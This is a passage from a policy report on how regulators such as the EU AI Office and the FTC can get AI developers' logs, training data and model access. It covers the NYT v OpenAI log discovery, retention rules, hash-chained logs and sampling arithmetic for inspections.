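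If the exemption covers internal tests completely, a company has stricter duties for a chatbot it already sells than for a more capable model it is still testing, and the AI Office must rely on the company to volunteer information about the second. If the exemption stops applying whenever a test might go wrong, researchers could have to answer to a regulator for ordinary experiments, which legislators wrote the exemption to prevent. Limiting the duty to how companies contain models with systemic risk would avoid most of that burden.

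### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The US has no equivalent of Article 91 for AI models, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can demand documents from companies in almost any industry. It usually does this with a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena it can use before deciding whether to sue.

On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to a source quoted in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the subpoenas concerned possible violations of consumer-protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

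That legal basis explains the interest in marketing. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can compare what a company told customers about safety with the company's incident records. It doesn't have to classify a model as dangerous first, and there is no exemption for research, but it does need a connection to consumers. A hack of another company's systems is a less obvious consumer harm, unless the developer had misled its own customers about how securely it tests its models.

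The FTC can question more people than the European Commission can under Article 91. Curi reports that the agency plans to make senior executives testify about their products and to send demands to other AI organisations. An outside testing laboratory could therefore have to hand over its own records of an incident, and officials could check them against the developer's account. But the FTC can't fine a company for ignoring a demand. It has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company can first petition the agency to withdraw or narrow it.

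The FTC hasn't disclosed what it has obtained from OpenAI and Anthropic, but an earlier inquiry gives a better idea of what compulsory questions can produce. In January 2024 the agency used a separate power to study industries, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their partnerships. A staff report based on the answers, published a year later, described terms that the companies had kept largely private, including investors' rights to a share of revenue and requirements that AI developers spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. This kind of inquiry works well for contracts because their terms are already written down. A written demand is less reliable for finding out what a model did during a test if nobody at the company has examined the records.

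## Access to logs

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require companies to keep logs of AI systems used for listed sensitive purposes such as hiring. It does not require the same of providers of general-purpose models, even models with systemic risk. To find out what such a model did, a regulator depends on the records the provider chose to keep, some of which last only 30 days.

### Five kinds of log

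"Audit log" can mean at least five different records, often in the hands of different companies.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can answer | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run records, such as settings, data versions and computing time | The developer; a cloud company has its own record of the chips used | How much compute the training took, and at what stage an ability or fault appeared | The developer decides |
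| Evaluation transcripts | The developer or an outside laboratory | What the model did in a test, and whether the published result is a fair summary | Whoever ran the test decides |
| User conversations | The company running the service, and sometimes its business customer | What people ask for and how the model responds | Often 30 days after deletion, but it varies by product |
| Traces of an agent's actions | Partly the developer, partly the company using the agent | Which steps the agent took, with which tools | Each company decides for its own part |
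| Records of access to the weights | The developer's security staff and any company hosting the weights | Who opened, copied or changed the model | Company security policy decides |

Developers rarely publish retention periods for anything except user conversations. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) gives these periods by product. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days. It removes API requests and answers from its logs after 30 days. Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never logs their traffic.

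An agent's trace is harder to assemble because it may be split between companies. If a bank uses an agent to tidy its files, the developer's log can show that the model issued a command to delete a folder, but only the bank's log shows whether the folder was deleted. If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer has no record of the command or its result.

A regulator that requests "the logs" can miss the relevant ones. Anthropic found its three intrusions of summer 2026 in records of its own tests, and a search of every customer conversation would have missed them.

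### Logging duties for high-risk systems

Three articles of the AI Act deal with logs of high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help with spotting risks and monitoring the system, but the Act mostly lets the provider choose which events to record. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, however, the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

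The provider must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation using the system. If an employer uses a hiring tool, the vendor will be responsible for most of the logs when the tool runs on the vendor's servers, and the employer will be when it runs on the employer's own computers. National authorities can obtain the provider's logs with a reasoned request.

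Six months is short for some of these uses. If an applicant is rejected in January and complains in August, the record may already have been deleted. The vendor could still be at fault, because a suitable retention period for a hiring tool is arguably as long as applicants have to bring a claim.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The July amendments delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports. For AI embedded in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt unless someone significantly modifies them.

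### The gap for general-purpose models

Articles 53 and 55, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models, don't mention logs. A provider must document its test results but doesn't have to keep the transcripts behind them. The nearest equivalent is the duty in Article 55 to track and document serious incidents, which helps only once someone has noticed an incident.

The European Commission says AI agents fall under the rules for both systems and models, so an agent that screens job applicants will need logs from December 2027. An agent that writes software usually won't need them, even if it runs on the same model and has far more freedom to act on other computers.

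The EU's code of practice commits signatories whose models pose systemic risk to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. They also commit to keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years and to monitor access to the devices that store unreleased weights. The code lists privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs as one possible way to monitor models already in use, but it sets no minimum period for keeping conversations or agent traces.

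The Commission can use Article 91 of the EU's AI Act to demand existing logs, but the article doesn't mention ordering companies to preserve them. The EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission order large platforms to retain documents. Without such an order, logs can expire before the Commission requests them. The Commission sent its first formal requests 34 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, by which time any ordinary API logs from the day of the disclosure would have expired.

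### Searching too many conversations to read

Storage is a weak excuse for not keeping logs. Suppose that a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, each taking up 5 kilobytes as text:

100,000,000 × 5 kilobytes = 500 gigabytes a day

Six months of conversations take up about 90 terabytes, which would fit on five large hard drives. Images and long agent traces need more space, but any company that can afford to run the model can also pay to store its text.

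If a reviewer can read 500 conversations a day, reading one day's traffic would take 200,000 reviewer-days. The practical choices are to read a random sample or search everything with software.

A random sample gives a good estimate of how common something is. Forty reviewers could read 20,000 conversations in a day. If they found no dangerous answers, they could be about 95 percent confident, by a standard rule of thumb, that the rate was below 3 in 20,000. But across the whole service, that could still mean up to 15,000 conversations with dangerous answers a day. If only 100 people a day get help with building a weapon, the sample has about a 2 percent chance of including any of their conversations.

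Automated search can cover every conversation, but it misses some harmful ones. A keyword search misses paraphrases and other languages. A classifier handles those better but also flags harmless conversations. If it wrongly flags one in a thousand of about 100 million harmless conversations a day, it produces 100,000 false alarms a day, enough to occupy 200 reviewers. Either method can also miss a user who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces spread across several accounts.

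A regulator can search all the logs and then read a random sample of those the search did not flag. The sample gives a rough idea of how much the search misses, though, like any sample, it may not include very rare events.

### The New York Times case

The fullest public test of access to an AI company's logs comes from a private lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other news organisations later brought similar claims. The plaintiffs sought ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work.

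On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered consumer chats and API traffic, including conversations that users had deleted. It did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise and education versions or zero-retention customers. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to web domains that the plaintiffs had named, mostly news sites.

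The parties argued for longer about which logs OpenAI should hand over. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The plaintiffs later asked for 120 million and eventually accepted the 20 million OpenAI proposed, with identifying details removed from the conversations. OpenAI then objected to producing the whole sample. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) proposed selecting potentially relevant conversations by "n-gram matching", which looks for runs of words that two texts share.

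Wang rejected the idea, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. A regulator would have good reason to resist a similar offer. The company's choice of search terms would determine which conversations were left out, and without those conversations nobody could work out how common the problem is.

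The first version of the sample was of little use because OpenAI had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 950 per conversation. Judge Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the sample with less redaction, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). OpenAI produced a less redacted version a week later.

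In March Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. The age of logs also matters in safety investigations, because recent logs record how a model behaves with its current safeguards and may reveal little about how it behaved without them.

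In July the news plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for destroying and hiding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and that some deletions continued after the preservation order. They say it replaced more than a million conversations in the agreed sample because the originals were gone. According to their brief, OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage, and it made tens of billions of conversations unsearchable by the way it compressed them. The plaintiffs also say OpenAI told the court it had no tool for searching its logs when it was already searching large sets of conversations for their articles.

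OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In August it accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026)). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion. In the March order, Wang found that the witness OpenAI designated to answer questions about its records was not properly prepared, and that his answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" a fair examination (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026)).

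Whoever is right about the deletions, the plaintiffs needed about two years, a judge and repeated sworn testimony to establish what logs existed and whether OpenAI could search them. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). A regulator would save time by first asking for an inventory of the logs the company keeps, their formats and retention periods, and the tools its own staff use to search them.

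### Keeping logs and protecting users

OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes ChatGPT as a place where 800 million people a week deal with some of the most personal parts of their lives. The company objected that the preservation order broke its promise to erase what users had deleted, and that the production order exposed the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A commentary, *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, adds that nobody had asked or notified those users.

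The court found the existing safeguards sufficient for OpenAI to produce the logs. The plaintiffs would get only 20 million conversations, OpenAI would remove identifying details first, and a protective order limited how the lawyers could use the material. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the sample was probably about one in a thousand or fewer.

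That is a reasonable answer when only a small group of lawyers, whom a judge can punish, sees the sample. It would not justify publishing the sample, because removing names doesn't reliably hide people's identities. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search queries of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of their names. Within days, New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. Conversations with a chatbot usually reveal more than search queries do.

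The court's safeguards also do little to address the objection to preservation, because a stored conversation can leak or attract further demands even if no lawyer reads it. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, challenged the company's privacy argument: "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". Deleting conversations sooner would protect users better than fighting court orders does, but it would leave investigators with less to examine.

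EU law doesn't fully resolve this conflict. Data-protection law allows companies to keep personal data only for as long as they need it. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), keeps that law in force alongside the Act. Even the six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems doesn't apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. A rule that made chatbot providers keep every conversation for years would therefore be hard to justify.

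Preserving a narrower set of logs looks more promising. The October 2025 order required OpenAI to preserve the logs of named accounts while normal deletion resumed for almost everyone else. After an incident, a regulator could similarly ask a company to preserve the logs of the accounts and test runs involved, if the regulator learns of the incident before those logs expire.

### Checking that logs are complete

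A company that wants to hide something can edit its logs before handing them over. Engineers can make such edits detectable with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. In a chained log, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash.

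Here is a log of access to a model's weights, with invented hashes of four characters (real ones are much longer):

| Entry | What the log records | Input to the hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, engineer opens the weights folder | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:04, engineer copies the weights to an outside server | 7c1e and entry 2 | b093 |
| 3 | 09:10, engineer logs out | b093 and entry 3 | 52fa |

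If someone later changes "an outside server" to "a backup server", the hash of entry 2 becomes, say, e8d4. The hash of entry 3 depends on that hash, so it changes too, and the chain no longer ends in 52fa. Deleting entry 2 has the same effect.

The hash chain alone can't expose tampering, because whoever controls the log can change an entry, recalculate every later hash and present a consistent forgery. The company therefore has to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the regulator, at regular intervals. If the regulator received the hash 52fa at 09:15, the company can't alter earlier entries without exposing the change. The company can send a hash every few minutes without revealing anything about the entries. Article 12 doesn't require this technique.

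Chaining can also work with deletion. The company can store each conversation separately and include only its hash in the chain. It calculates the hash from the text plus a random number, so that nobody can find the text by guessing. After 30 days the company erases the conversation and the random number. The chain still proves that the log had an entry for that conversation's time, and anyone can check whether a conversation the company kept is genuine.

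But a hash can't reveal an event that the log never recorded. If the engineer had copied the weights with a tool that bypassed the logging software, the log would contain only the opening of the folder and the logout. The computer would have calculated the second hash from 7c1e and the logout entry, and every check would succeed. The chain shows that nobody has altered the record since the hashes left the company, but it doesn't show that the record was complete.

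A regulator needs a second record, one the developer doesn't control, to find events missing from the developer's log. A cloud company's network data would show a huge transfer even if the developer's log didn't. Billing records provide a similar check on API traffic. Customers pay by the amount of text, so the total they paid for should match the total in the logs.

The regulator could also test whether the logs are complete by sending queries to the model from ordinary accounts at random times, then asking for the logs and checking that its queries are there. If the company had failed to record a random 5 percent of its traffic, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least one of 60 such queries would be missing. The test is much weaker if the company can recognise the regulator's accounts. It also covers only the public service, because an outsider can't plant a query in an internal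 test or training run. For those, the regulator needs records from the cloud company or an employee willing to talk.

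## Access to training data

The EU AI Act gives authorities a right of full access to the data sets used to develop high-risk AI systems. It does not extend this right to general-purpose models, even those with systemic risk. For these models, the public gets a summary of the training content, and the AI Office can get a more technical description.

Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether the fictional model Tern was trained on papers about making flu viruses more contagious. Orrin Labs' public summary might list a large collection of scientific articles, and its technical documentation might mention that staff filtered out some of the virology. Someone would still have to search the data itself to find out whether the filter removed the flu papers.

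### The public summary

Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source providers, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which requires more detail about some sources than others.

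| Source of the data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public data sets | The name of each large one, with a link, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether the provider has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Other private data sets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
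| Websites the provider scraped | The names and behaviour of its crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other products |
| Synthetic data (data generated by AI) | The names of the models that generated it if they are on the market, and information about any others |

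A public data set is "large" if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its type used in training. If Orrin used 10 trillion tokens from public text collections, the cut-off would be 300 billion tokens, so Orrin wouldn't have to name a collection of 250 billion, roughly the text of two million books.

The size bands are even coarser. A provider ticks one of three boxes for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion (a 10,000-fold range), or more than 10 trillion. Providers don't have to reveal what proportion of the data came from each source. They describe how they removed illegal content, but not how they selected data to make the model more capable, which is what a safety investigator would most want to know.

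The Commission designed the summary mainly to help people enforce their rights, such as copyright and data protection, without exposing trade secrets. Even for that purpose it is limited, since a novelist might learn that a company scraped a website that hosts her book, but not whether the book ended up in the training data. If the site is outside the top 10 percent, the Commission recommends but does not require that companies tell rights holders on request whether they scraped it. The AI Office checks whether providers have filled in the template correctly and doesn't investigate individual works.

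Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries of training content in January 2026 and found four. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the four against 242 checks, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft may not have intended as its official summary. Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, got 93 percent for transparency and Phi-4 got 33 percent. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about public data by stating that it follows the law on personal information.

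A high score shows that a provider filled in the form well, but readers may still learn little about the training data. The image company Bria scored 87 percent for transparency, but it had trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail. The Polish model Bielik also scored well, but it is a fine-tuned Mistral model. A company that modifies another provider's model has to describe only the data it added, and Mistral had published no summary of the data behind the original model.

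### Documentation for the AI Office

The AI Office can learn from the technical documentation about the selection choices that the public summary leaves out. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must cover the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them. It must also describe how the provider checked for unsuitable sources and, where applicable, for biases.

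The documentation is still the provider's own account. Orrin could truthfully write that it used a classifier to remove dangerous virology papers, even if the classifier missed half of them. The documentation is most useful for deciding what to ask next, such as how many papers the classifier removed and how Orrin measured its error rate.

### Data sets behind high-risk systems

Article 74(12) gives much stronger powers to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale. A provider of a high-risk system must give them "full access" to its documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their tasks. Developers use validation data to tune a system and testing data to check it independently before release. Authorities can examine all three kinds of data remotely where appropriate, with security safeguards.

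With a hiring tool, for example, an authority could count the job applications in the training data that came from women over 50. It could also check whether the vendor had tested the tool on applications also used to train it, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

Access to source code is harder to get. Under Article 74(13), the authority must make a reasoned request, must need the code to assess whether the system meets the legal requirements, and must already have exhausted checks based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

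For general-purpose models the priority is reversed, because Article 92 expressly mentions access to the model and its source code but not to the training data. There is a practical case for the difference. A hiring tool's training data may be small enough to examine closely, and a bias in it can carry directly into the tool's decisions. A general-purpose model learns from far more data, and officials can find out what it does more quickly by testing it. But testing can't settle every question about the data, including whether the public summary of it is true.

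### Whether a request for information can reach the data

The Commission's best way to get at the data behind a general-purpose model is to request "additional information" under Article 91. The items that Christoph says it can request include technical documentation, training-data summaries and model reports, which are all documents about the data.

A data set is information in the ordinary sense, and nothing in Article 91 excludes it. But when legislators wanted authorities to have data sets, in Article 74, they listed them explicitly and separately from documentation. A provider would argue that they left data sets out of Article 91 on purpose.

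The requirement that the information be "necessary" probably matters more than the definition. To check the published list of domains, the AI Office needs a table showing how much text came from each website, not the text itself. To check whether Orrin's virology filter worked, it needs a sample of the papers that passed through. The Commission could probably justify both requests, but it would struggle to show that it needs a copy of the whole dataset. Article 91 therefore fills part of the gap, through inventories, counts, search results and samples. Unless the Commission can also observe the work, it has to trust the provider to run the searches and draw the samples honestly.

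### Systems built on a provider's own model

A regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 amended Article 75 and may give the AI Office a second route to training data. The Office already had a role in supervising AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. It is now the only supervisor of most such systems, even if different companies in the same group developed the model and the system. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and systems provided by the police or banks.

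If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on one of its own models, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model. If a French start-up built a hiring tool on the same model, a French authority would supervise the tool, and the start-up couldn't give that authority OpenAI's training data because it wouldn't have the data.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can now use the powers in Article 74(12) and (13), either through a simple request, which a company may decline, or through a binding decision. It can also inspect remotely or enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy data, and question staff. It can order a company to retain data, which Article 91 doesn't provide for. A company that defies a binding order risks daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover.

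It is less clear whether these powers cover the data used to train the underlying model. The Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines training data as data used for "fitting [the] learnable parameters" of an AI system. Most of a hiring tool's parameters are the underlying model's weights, so the definition, read literally, includes all the text used to train that model. OpenAI could reply that Article 74(12) covers only data used to develop the high-risk system, and that it used the text to develop a model long before it planned a hiring tool.

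The literal reading is plausible, but it would help less than it seems to, because access is limited to what the authority needs. In an investigation into unfair hiring, officials might get samples of text about jobs, gender or age, but they wouldn't need to search for virology papers. They could also use what they learned in a case about the model, because the regulation allows them to use the information for any purpose under the AI Act. A company can avoid this kind of access by leaving the high-risk products to its customers.

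Regulators will have little to enforce with their data powers until the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. Some procedural rules are also unfinished. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Such protection could matter to a data supplier or contractor who knows what data a developer used.

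### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies or open-weight models in general.

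California's law requires developers to address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data sets, the number of data points, how each data set serves the system's purpose, and when the data was collected. Developers must also say whether the data is licensed and whether it contains personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights. The law doesn't require a list of websites, so it is less useful than the EU template to someone checking a particular site. But its reference to "sources or owners" might require developers to name the companies that license data to them, which the EU template doesn't.

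In practice, companies have described their training data in broad terms. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for its systems under headings such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. A reader can't tell from those headings what went into a particular model.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law is too vague and forces it to speak against its will. California answered that the law asks only for general descriptions and that xAI hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

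On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but the company had to show that it was likely to.

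xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and it is considering only whether to suspend the law for now. Until it rules, xAI has to comply. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

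### China's rules on explaining data

Under China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider whose service is inspected must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its rules for labelling the data, and how its algorithm works. It must also give inspectors any necessary technical and data support. That support could include the data itself, although the measures don't grant full access as Article 74(12) of the EU AI Act does. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

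Under the 2024 technical standard behind China's security assessments, a provider must check a source before collecting data from it, and must not use the source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful by the standard's definition. In the later assessment, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. The provider can carry out this assessment itself.

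### What an inspection can find

Inspectors need a different search for each kind of material.

| What they look for | How they can search | Why the result may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions, such as how to make a virus more contagious | Search for technical terms, then have experts read the matches | The same knowledge may be scattered across papers that are harmless individually |
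| Personal data | Search for names and for patterns such as phone numbers | Many pages name people lawfully, as news articles do |
| Copyrighted works | Compare the data with a library of known works | A match may come from a licensed copy or a quotation |
| Test questions and answers | Compare the data with published tests | The comparison misses translations and paraphrases |

Test answers in training data matter to a regulator because they can make a model look more capable than it is. If a model has seen the answers to a biology exam, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it tried to remove text that overlapped with its tests, but a bug left some of it in. By the time the company noticed, retraining would have cost too much.

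A search for known illegal files can be very precise. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University searched LAION-5B, a public collection of more than 5 billion links to images, using digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 matches. A similar search of a company's private data could test allegations that outsiders can't check. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, a proposed class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on abusive images that Grok itself generated.

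### Searching 60 terabytes of text

The training data of a leading model is large but not unmanageable. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so for 15 trillion tokens:

15,000,000,000,000 × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes

A training dataset of about 60 terabytes would fit on three or four large hard drives. A computer that reads 1 gigabyte per second would scan it in about 17 hours, and 100 such computers would take about ten minutes. Inspectors can therefore search every document for a phrase or a known text.

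Inspectors can't read every document in a training set of 15 trillion tokens, which contains 15 billion documents if the average one has 1,000 tokens. They have to read a random sample to check for material that nobody can describe precisely enough to search for.

Suppose that one document in 100,000 gives dangerous advice. The chance that a single random document is harmless is 0.99999, and the chance that all *n* documents in a sample are harmless is 0.99999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous document, inspectors have to get that figure down to 5 percent:

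0.99999^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 300,000

The required sample is nearly the same size whether the full collection has 15 billion documents or 15 trillion. Thirty people who each read 500 documents a day would need 20 working days to read the 300,000 documents. If they failed to recognise a fifth of the dangerous documents they read, the sample would have to grow to about 375,000. The 4,000 pieces in the Chinese standard would have only a 4 percent chance of including a dangerous document.

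If the 15 billion documents included only 1,000 dangerous ones, or one in 15 million, inspectors would need to sample about 45 million. They could use a smaller sample if they narrowed the search first. If all 1,000 were among 10 million biology papers, a random sample of 30,000 of those papers would be enough.

The company shouldn't choose the sample. It could give the inspectors a numbered list of every training document, with a hash of each one so that it couldn't swap any unnoticed. The inspectors could then pick numbers at random. As with logs, inspectors couldn't use the hashes to detect documents the company removed before making the list, so they would also have to compare the list with records from the training run.

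### Inspecting data without taking it away

A regulator may not want its own copy of a developer's training data, even though copying 60 terabytes is easy. The copy could contain trade secrets, personal data and instructions for making weapons, and the regulator would have to protect all of it. Inspectors can instead work on the developer's premises, or send the developer a search program and watch it run.

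Regulators could inspect training data the way lawyers have in the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. In 2024 the company agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors examine training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. They could take notes but not copy the data into them. For lawyers representing The New York Times and other newspapers, OpenAI set up virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on which they searched the data.

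In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers, who had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data, reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, so the lawyers had to redo a lot of the work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that they had asked for. Inspectors who work on a company's computers therefore need a separate copy of their programs and results.

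A secure room can also let the company see what inspectors are looking for. If they search for a particular pathogen, the company can guess what they will ask about next. Inspectors can hide the real target among many other searches, or run the search program on a machine the company can't monitor.

### What the data can't reveal

Some of the data may no longer exist. Court papers unsealed in 2024 revealed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books it had used to train GPT-3. Collections of links, such as LAION-5B, lose content as websites remove images. For models that were on the market before August 2025, the EU template lets a provider explain what is missing if it can't find the information despite its best efforts, or if retrieving it would be disproportionately hard.

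Licences can cause a similar problem. A publisher's licence may require the developer to delete its articles when the contract ends, or to keep them confidential. A confidentiality clause doesn't normally override a legal order, but disputes over it can delay an inspection.

Synthetic data is harder to interpret even when all of it is available. If Orrin trained Tern on answers from a stronger model, Tern's abilities may come partly from data that only the stronger model's developer has. Synthetic data can also carry traits that an inspector wouldn't notice by reading it. In 2025 researchers, including some at Anthropic, gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models, so it doesn't apply to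 all synthetic data.

The link between data and capability is weak in other ways too. A model can combine facts from harmless textbooks into a dangerous plan. It can also learn by trial and error when developers give it programming tasks and reward the attempts that work. A model trained this way may become good at breaking into computers even if its training data included no hacking manuals, and regulators couldn't find out why by searching the documents it was trained on.

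In 2025, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained several models after filtering out text related to biological weapons. The models contained much less knowledge of the subject and resisted considerable retraining on the missing material, while their performance on general tasks stayed about the same. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and an agent with a web browser might find such information and add it to its own prompt. Finding that a developer filtered its data well is therefore good evidence about what knowledge a model contains, but weaker evidence about what it can do with tools.

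## Access to the model and official testing

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission order a provider to give official testers access to a general-purpose model, including its weights. The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power yet. When EU officials wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, they negotiated for months instead.

### When the Commission can evaluate a model

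Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance if documents prove insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without first requesting documents. The European Commission's online edition of the article gives an alert from the scientific panel as the typical reason for a risk investigation, but the Office can start one without an alert.

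These conditions make it awkward to test a capable model that the Commission hasn't designated. Suppose researchers report that Tern, a fictional model from Orrin Labs, is good at hacking, and Orrin still has only the ordinary duties. The AI Office would have to request Orrin's documents, find them insufficient and then name a duty that a test would help to check. Providers of undesignated models have no duty to make them hard to misuse, so the Office would probably have to say it was checking the test results in Orrin's technical documentation. Designating Tern first would be simpler, but the Commission might need the test to justify the designation.

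The Office must consult the board of member-state representatives before any evaluation, but doesn't need its approval. A request for access must contain much the same details as a request for information, along with the Commission's reasons. The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider beforehand about its internal tests and safeguards, which could keep officials from repeating the company's work.

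### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The implementing regulation of July 2026 lists the kinds of access this covers, from ordinary API use to access to the weights and the hosting infrastructure. Under the European Commission's text, its decision must specify the kinds of access it wants, the conditions and the deadline.

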